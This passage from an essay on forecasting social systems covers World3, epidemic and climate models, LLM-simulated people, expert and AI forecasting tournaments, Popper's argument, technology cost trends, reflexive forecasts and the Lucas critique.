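The World3 model links population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution through feedback loops, and simulates the years 1900 to 2100. Factories produce more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As resources run down, extraction takes more of the capital and leaves too little to replace worn-out machines. Industry then shrinks, farms lose their supply of fertiliser and machinery, and death rates rise.

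In the "standard run", which continued existing trends, this collapse came before 2100. Doubling the stock of resources led to a collapse through pollution instead. Adding better technology postponed the crisis. The simulated world became stable only when the modellers also stopped the growth of population and industry. They said the runs showed tendencies of the system and were not exact predictions.

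The book's chromium example shows why extra resources helped so little. If known reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they last

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

Known chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years if use had stayed constant. With use growing by 2.6 per cent a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted only 154.

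In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus attacked World2, an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester on which the team had built. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not based the model's relationships on data, and had left out technical progress and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had considered single relationships in isolation, when several forces act together in the model. This was partly fair, but Forrester did not supply the missing data.

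*Models of Doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, tested World3 and found that steady improvements of a per cent or two a year in resource supply and pollution control could keep postponing the collapse. The chromium formula shows why. If recycling and thrift reduce the growth in use from 2.6 to 0.6 per cent a year, the original reserves last 210 years, longer than reserves five times as large would last with use still growing at 2.6 per cent. World3's collapse therefore depended heavily on a guess that technology would improve in single steps while demand grew exponentially.

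Later comparisons with real data have been more favourable. *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (Graham Turner, 2008) found that the standard run fitted the data well. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Gaya Herrington, 2021) found that two other runs fitted best, one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

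These comparisons only weakly support the modelled collapse, because most of the runs differ little before about 2020. A modeller who had assumed continued growth would also have matched the data. Fifty years of observations have not yet tested the turning point, which is what a government would have wanted to know.

### Epidemic models

Epidemic modellers have a sounder theory and far more cases to learn from. In the simplest model, where people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches a disease satisfies

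$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

where *R*₀ is the average number of people each early case infects. For an *R*₀ of 2.4, *z* is 88 per cent. Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London used a much more detailed simulation, with households, schools and workplaces, in their report of 16 March 2020 on measures against COVID-19. It gave 81 per cent, which implied about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

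Those figures were for a scenario the report called unlikely, in which governments did nothing and people carried on as usual. The roughly 230,000 deaths in the United Kingdom by mid-2023 neither refute nor confirm those projections, because the country took precautions and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Sweden allows a rough test, because it kept most businesses and schools for younger children open. In April 2020 Gardner and colleagues published *Intervention Strategies against COVID-19 and Their Estimated Impact on Swedish Healthcare Capacity*, which adapted the Imperial approach. They estimated at least 96,000 deaths by 1 July without any measures and about 15 per cent fewer under existing policy. The actual number was around 5,500. Swedes had reduced their contacts much more than the modellers assumed. (People also respond to the forecasts themselves, which is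 a separate difficulty.)

Short-range forecasts did better. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly predictions from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) reports that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Deaths are relatively easy to forecast over a few weeks because many of those who will die are already infected.

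New cases were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of cases up to four weeks ahead. Most teams beat a simple baseline overall, but during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges meant to contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time. Hospitals could use the forecasts to plan staffing in steady periods, but not to anticipate a wave.

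### Climate models

Climate is a useful contrast because the atmosphere is chaotic and scientists have still forecast its average temperature well. Chaos prevents anyone from knowing the weather on a given day in 2050, but the long-run average depends mainly on how much energy the planet receives and loses. To a good approximation, the warming that carbon dioxide eventually causes is

$$\Delta T = S\,\log_2\frac{C}{C_0}$$

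where *C* is the concentration, *C*₀ the pre-industrial concentration and *S* the warming from a doubling, probably about 3°C. Because of the logarithm, overestimating the concentration by 10 per cent adds only about 0.4°C to the forecast.

Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the temperatures that followed, and four more agreed once the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. The models' physics was therefore more accurate than the emissions forecasts.

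Climate scientists mostly use scenarios of future emissions instead of trying to forecast them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report gave best estimates of 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century if emissions fall very fast and 4.4°C if they keep growing strongly. Uncertainty about the physics also matters, since the likely range within the highest scenario is 3.3 to 5.7°C. But the difference between scenarios is larger, and which one comes closest to reality depends on politics, prices and inventions.

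### Simulated people

The newest social models replace equations with AI agents, language models instructed to respond as particular people would. They revive part of Helbing's hope because the agents can answer questions that no modeller wrote an equation for.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents matched their interviewees' answers to about 69 per cent of questions from a standard social survey. When the interviewees retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the agents were 85 per cent as accurate as the interviewees were consistent. Agents built from demographic facts alone scored about 14 points lower on this relative measure.

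Agents can also predict average effects in experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although GPT-4 tended to exaggerate their size.

Predictions about individuals were much worse in a broader test. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on people and on agents built from those people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The agents' answers were about 75 per cent accurate, but agents given only a person's demographic details did equally well. Across individuals, the correlation between agents and people was only about 0.2, so the agents explained roughly 4 per cent of the variance. That is about as poor as the weakest forecasts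 in the Fragile Families Challenge.

Simulated populations also tend to be too uniform. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT rate political and social groups as American survey respondents would. Its average ratings were close to those of real respondents, but its answers varied too little, and about half of the estimated relationships between respondents' characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from those in the real survey. Agents that run on the same language model share its errors, so adding more agents does not average those errors out.

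In all four studies, agents answered questions separately. A model of a society also has to reproduce what happens when people copy, persuade and frighten each other. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations in which agents interact and found that many researchers had judged them mainly by whether the behaviour looked believable. A government cannot use that test to judge whether a simulated bank run would happen in a real city.

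## Forecasts by experts, crowds and trend lines

Governments get most of their forecasts from people and few from simulations of society. For a long time nobody knew how accurate those forecasts were, because a warning that a crisis "may soon follow" has no deadline and so can never be proved wrong. Researchers can score a forecast only if it gives a probability and a date for an outcome that anyone can check.

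The usual score is one that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a government will fall by June and a 30 per cent chance that a currency will be devalued. The government falls, but the currency is not devalued. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

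*ForecastBench* (2024), a paper on testing AI forecasters, points out that the score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, but a worse 0.30 for rounding it up to certainty.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing forecasts by people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock asked each expert to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth being below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher.

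Tetlock's study included 284 experts. His own summary, in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), gives about 29,000 predictions, while the Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each of the three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

The average expert did only slightly better than chance, meaning equal probabilities for all three outcomes. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the experts. But Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that Tetlock found two overlapping groups. He called them hedgehogs, who explain most events by one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ones. The hedgehogs did worse than chance, while the foxes did better than chance and sometimes better than the simple rules, though not by much.

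The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Tackling Tetlock* (Econlib, 2005), was impressed by Tetlock's work but thought the choice of questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock did not offer absurd outcomes, so experts got no credit for knowing that an economy will not grow by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same kind of question did far worse than the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, accepts this but thinks experts should be compared with simple extrapolation, and by that standard they still did badly. That seems the fairer test for a government, which can extrapolate a trend for almost nothing.

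Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with a team of thousands of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. Each year they picked the most accurate 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", and had them work in groups. Most stayed well above average the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

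Superforecasters are also better at forecasting further ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so the finding is only weak evidence about forecasts for policies meant to last for decades.

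Accuracy over longer periods depends heavily on the subject. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock wrote that his original experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In 2023 he and colleagues published a study of forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Weapons programmes take many years and leave traces, which probably makes them easier for specialists to predict.

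### Social scientists against simple baselines

Social scientists study the causes of social trends, so they might forecast them better than commentators do. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella et al., 2023) tested their forecasts in two tournaments on twelve monthly measures of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and several kinds of racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of data and predicted the twelve months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams received six more months of data and predicted the last six of those twelve months.

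The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple methods. One predicted the historical average, another let the latest value drift at random by amounts typical of the past, and the third extended a straight-line trend. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public.

The scientists beat all three methods in only one of the twelve domains in the first tournament and in five in the second. They were clearly more accurate than the public in four domains, including life satisfaction, and about equally accurate in the other eight. In the second tournament, the straight-line forecast of polarisation had roughly half the scientists' error.

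This test is demanding because nobody knows beforehand which simple method will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three methods in three domains and then in seven. They were also forecasting the first year of a pandemic, and their errors were larger for the first six months than for the next six, when many measures drifted back towards normal. With data from the early pandemic, the same teams reduced the error of their forecasts for November to April by about a fifth.

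About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and they did worse than teams that modelled past data. Grossmann and colleagues also found that simpler models predicted better than complex ones. A ministry that commissions a forecast of public attitudes should therefore ask for a straight-line projection of past data to compare it with.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Language models can now make forecasts of this kind for a few dollars. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In 2025 FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters.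 In July 2026 FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

The superforecasters are a weak baseline for that comparison. They answered only once, in July 2024, so FRI has to compare their accuracy with the machines' on different questions, adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although superforecasters owe much of their accuracy to discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

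Good Judgment's other objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price for each market question. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the market price and found 442 significantly less accurate. After correction for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have passed the test for greater accuracy if it had been the only entry tested.

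Dominus also reports that ForecastBench runs some standard models with and without the market price, a comparison that matters more to risk managers because they usually have no market to consult. Without the price, the models scored barely better than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. Cassi and similar systems would probably do better because they search for news and combine several models, but their scores don't show by how much.

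Metaculus, a forecasting website, tests bots against up-to-date human forecasts. In December 2026 Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

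In September 2026 a bot also won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours on the bot. According to the Hindustan Times article, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and the questions run for only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but thinks AI forecasters now come close to skilled humans, which looks right for short-range questions.

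### Popper's argument

If forecasters are this good at questions that close within months, better methods might eventually work for decades too. The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical barrier. His argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
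3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument for premise 2 is that predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. If a physicist could write down on Monday the theory a colleague will find on Friday, the discovery would happen on Monday.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this with a story set in the Old Stone Age. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just done so.

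Many historical examples support Popper. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within weeks, too late for forecasts of world politics made that summer, which could hardly have included the atomic bomb.

But the conclusion is broader than the premises justify. Premise 1 is true of history as a whole, but a particular hazard may depend on something that new knowledge will hardly affect, such as the number of seventy-year-olds in ten years' time. Popper partly accepted this. He said his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists could still predict what would follow under stated conditions.

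Premise 2 is also ambiguous. MacIntyre's forecaster invents the wheel by describing how it works. He could instead have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and he would have been right without inventing anything. One possible reply to Popper is therefore that people can forecast how well a technology will perform without knowing the discoveries that will improve it. Unlike most disputes in the philosophy of history, this one can be tested on data.

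### Testing the reply on technology prices

The American engineer Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. In general form, Wright's law is

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-w}$$

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *x* the total number produced so far, and *w* a constant for each technology. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost fall by a constant percentage every year, whatever the amount produced. If total production grows at a steady rate *g*, then *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*gt*), and Wright's law turns into Moore's law with cost falling at the rate *wg*. That is probably why *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better. The two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. They have different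 implications for policy, though. If Wright's law is the true cause, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it early.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how reliable such trends are, using price records for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester and beer. At each date in the records, the paper used only the latest six years of data to extend the trend by up to 20 years, then compared the forecast with the actual price. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

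In their basic model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the forecast *τ* years ahead is then

$$\sigma_\tau = K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term *τ* comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year. Actual errors were larger than this, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every distance up to 20 years.

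For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their method gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Middle forecast | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

By 2024 cheap Chinese panels sold for about 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 money, just inside the range. So the method gave a fair idea of the price even though nobody knew which discoveries would reduce it. Popper's second premise therefore holds for what inventors will discover, but not for how much their discoveries will improve an existing product.

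Popper could reasonably point to limits in this success. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and used the whole record to drop the 13 that had not clearly improved, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both appeared in the 1950s, and since then the price of solar panels has fallen by a factor of about 2,330 while nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive. A trend line also needs an existing product with a price, so in 1933 it could not have predicted the atomic bomb.

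Experts had access to the same trends and often ignored them. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Official projections for solar power were too pessimistic. Year after year, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, showed yearly installations levelling off, but they rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2014 to about 600 in 2024. The agency replies that its scenarios show where present policies lead and are not forecasts, but governments and investors often treat them as such.

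Extrapolation can also go badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond contrast two projections for solar energy. In an IEA scenario that was optimistic for its time, solar panels generate 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. In a simple extrapolation, solar energy meets 20 per cent of all energy demand by 2027. Solar power supplied about 7 per cent of electricity in 2024, twice its share three years earlier, so it could pass the IEA's figure about twenty years early. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be several times too high. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on prices and hoped to develop a similar one for production.

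### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI capability have a mixed record. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their median answers "just right" overall, though it called the grading subjective. Later forecasters were mostly too cautious. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems.

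In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that closed by mid-2025. Both did badly on AI. The superforecasters gave roughly a 2 per cent chance, and the experts about 9 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

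Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasts for a set of 2025 benchmarks came closer to the actual results. The main failure was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had expected the test to be hard and had not extended its existing trend.

Superforecasters even underestimated how quickly AI forecasting would improve. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median forecast in February 2026 was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. A trend line in FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. FRI announced parity in July 2026. If that claim is right, the trend line's date was a few months too late and the superforecasters'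 date was more than a year too late.

Trend lines have also underestimated AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR first estimated, in March 2025, that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend from 60 minutes gives a little under four hours by March 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview evaluated in March 2026, which is about as much as METR's tasks can measure reliably.

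*AI 2027*, a scenario by five researchers at the AI Futures Project, made the opposite error. Published in early 2025, it described month by month how AI might surpass human abilities by 2027. According to Observer, the researchers graded their predictions in February 2026 and found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected. They then moved their likely date for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032. They still predicted the general direction much better than the forecasters who had thought an Olympiad gold medal so unlikely.

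Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives another example of excessive caution. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. By late November, thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196* was reporting that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis.

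Astral Codex Ten considers two explanations for these misses. The first is bad luck. All AI forecasts depend on the same progress, so a single surprise makes many of them wrong together, just as correlated risks can ruin an insurer. The second is that good forecasters start from how often similar events happened in the past and adjust slightly, which fails in a field that changes quickly.

The evidence slightly favours the second explanation, because similar surprises have recurred since 2022 and forecasters who extended recent trends usually came closer. But the sample covers only one technology over a few years, which is too little to tell whether the trends will continue.

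### From capability to social effects

A correct forecast of a capability may still not help a manager decide what to do. Harford, an economist and columnist, retells a story about planners at a large mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Even if their figure was right, it did not show that people would want the power in laptops and game consoles, which the company did not make.

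The same gap appears in forecasts of AI. The Observer article credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would do well in coding and research while people were slow to adopt them elsewhere. OpenAI's shopping feature had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart, although roughly half the users of Walmart's app tried the shop's own chatbot. The article faults the scenario for placing the economic disruption too late, at the end of 2026, but the article's evidence is thin and relies partly on higher unemployment among recent American graduates, which may have other causes. Benchmarks give scores for AI's abilities, but there is no agreed measure of its economic effect against which to grade such forecasts.

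Even a forecast of AI capability can depend on human choices, as it did with the hacking benchmark Cybench. Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. They misjudged what the companies would do as well as what the models could do. Forecasts of jobs, crime or elections depend on many more such choices.

A manager also needs to predict what will happen if he acts and if he does not, which is what the prediction claim is about. Nearly all the tournaments ask only whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

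Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about the effects of a decision. A party may win an election because the economy is already doing badly, so a bad economy after its victory would not show that its policies were to blame. Similarly, more people may die in years when a ministry issues flood warnings because it issues them when floods are likely. FRI is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times, which governments cannot do with a country.

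## Reflexivity: forecasts and rules that change behaviour

In social systems, forecasts and rules change the behaviour they concern, a property called reflexivity. A forecast that influences decisions also influences what happens next, so a government that publishes one has to predict the effect of publishing it.

Reflexivity is different from complexity. The atmosphere is complex and chaotic, but a forecast of rain does not affect the clouds. A road network is both complex and reflexive. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of an app that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up. Better traffic data would not solve this problem, because the forecast was accurate until drivers acted on it.

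The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts made accurate economic forecasting impossible. If he was right, the claim that societies can be predicted fails wherever people pay attention to the forecast.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), illustrates the problem with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank collapses within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right.

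He called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", now usually known as a self-defeating prophecy. A warning that a flood will drown hundreds of people is wrong if everybody leaves in time. This successful warning would be rated a bad forecast on accuracy measures such as the Brier score.

Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could then find jobs only by replacing strikers, which seemed to confirm the unionists' claim. Strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. Anyone who uses records to decide whom to exclude should therefore ask whether earlier exclusions helped produce those records.

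Self-fulfilling effects are real but often modest, and most forecasts that come true probably do so because they were right to begin with. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) reviews experiments in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, 63 per cent of those pupils scored above the other pupils' median on a later IQ test, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no effect. But teachers' ordinary expectations mostly matched their pupils' past results. Bank runs also did less damage than Merton's story suggests. In the American panic of 1893, runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but in the Chicago panic of 1932 the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived.

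### Can a published forecast come true?

Suppose a health ministry expects 80,000 cases of a disease if it publishes nothing. People take more precautions when the forecast is higher, and every thousand cases in the forecast prevents 500. If the ministry publishes a forecast of *f* thousand, the number of cases in thousands will be

$$R(f) = 80 - 0.5f$$

Suppose a ministry forecasts *f* thousand cases, and people take more care when the forecast is higher, so that 80 − 0.5*f* thousand cases occur. If the ministry publishes a forecast of 80,000, only 40,000 occur. If it publishes 40,000, people relax and 60,000 occur. A correct forecast has to equal the outcome it causes, so *f* = 80 − 0.5*f*, which gives *f* ≈ 53.3, or about 53,300 cases.

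Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts that year. The outcome must have a lower and an upper limit, and it must respond to the forecast without jumps. When the forecast is at the lower limit, the outcome can't be below it, and when the forecast is at the upper limit, the outcome can't be above it. As the forecast rises from the lower limit to the upper, the outcome minus the forecast therefore goes from positive (or zero) to negative (or zero). Since this difference changes without jumps, it must be zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast is correct.

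The proof fails if the response has a jump. Suppose the government closes schools whenever the forecast reaches 50,000 cases:

$$R(f) = \begin{cases} 80 & \text{if } f < 50 \\ 20 & \text{if } f \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

If every published forecast below 50 leads to an outcome of 80, and every forecast of 50 or more leads to an outcome of 20, no published forecast can be right. Officials often create jumps like this because a rule that triggers action at a fixed threshold is easy to write and enforce.

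*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasts chosen partly at random can be right on average, even when people's response to them has jumps. In the school example, the ministry could toss a coin each season and publish a forecast of either 49,900 or 50,000 cases. Over many seasons, the forecasts and the cases would both average about 50,000. A forecaster can learn such a method from past outcomes without knowing how people respond. But Perdomo proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variance in outcomes, as in this example. Each season's forecast is wrong by about 30,000 cases, so a hospital could not use it to decide how many beds to prepare.

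Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing people's whole response, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If people react only half as strongly as the ministry assumed, the true response, in thousands of cases, is 80 − 0.25*f*. The forecast of 53,300 cases then leads to 66,700, and the correct forecast would have been 64,000. The modellers who overestimated Sweden's COVID-19 deaths had misjudged how people would respond to the epidemic itself, which is probably easier to predict than their response to a published number.

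Elections, Simon's own subject, show how hard it is to measure a forecast's effect on behaviour. Voters may move towards the party that leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or towards the one that trails (the underdog effect). The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about the strength of both. A pollster would therefore not know how much to adjust a forecast for its own influence.

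A ministry might instead find the right number by trial and error, each season publishing the previous season's case count as its forecast. With the first response, its forecasts would be 80, 40, 60, 50, 55 thousand and so on, and each error would be half the one before. If each thousand cases in the forecast prevented 1,200 cases, the correct forecast would be 36.4 thousand, but a ministry that started at 40 thousand would go to 32, then 41.6, then 30.1, moving further away each time. Trial and error works in this example only if each extra thousand cases in the forecast changes the outcome by less than a thousand.

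Conflicting forecasts may also each come true if people believe them. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, from those who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Among depositors, "almost nobody will withdraw" and "almost everybody will withdraw" can both be correct in this way. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either forecast, and whoever chooses between them also decides whether there is a run on the bank.

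The health ministry faces a similar choice. Publishing a forecast of 80 would lead to 13,300 fewer cases than publishing the correct 53.3, so a ministry that cares only about health has a reason to exaggerate. People would probably notice later and stop believing its forecasts. Experts can calculate both outcomes, but whether to mislead the public for its own good is a political and moral question.

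Morgenstern was therefore wrong that reflexivity always rules out a correct forecast. However, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the analysis to a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The Lucas critique

People respond to policies as well as to forecasts. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas drew on this fact to criticise the models governments used to choose economic policies. The models relied on relationships in past data. Lucas argued that these relationships partly reflected how people had behaved under past policies, so a new policy would change both the behaviour and the relationships.

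His best-known target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected when they agreed their wages:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^{e})$$

Here *u* is the unemployment rate, *π* is inflation and *πᵉ* is expected inflation, all in per cent. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper for firms, so they hire more people. If people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, the data will fit *u* = 6 − 0.5*π*. A government that trusts this formula might choose inflation of 6 per cent to reduce unemployment to 3 per cent.

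| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| First year | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| After people come to expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| First year back at 2% | 6% | 2% | 7% |

The policy works for a year. Then people expect higher inflation and ask for higher wages, so unemployment returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 6 per cent. The formula described the past correctly but stopped holding once policy tried to exploit it.

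American experience roughly fits this story. Between 1969 and 1975, inflation rose from about 5.5 to about 9 per cent and unemployment from 3.5 to 8.5 per cent. But oil prices also quadrupled in that period, and many economists blamed them more than any change in expectations.

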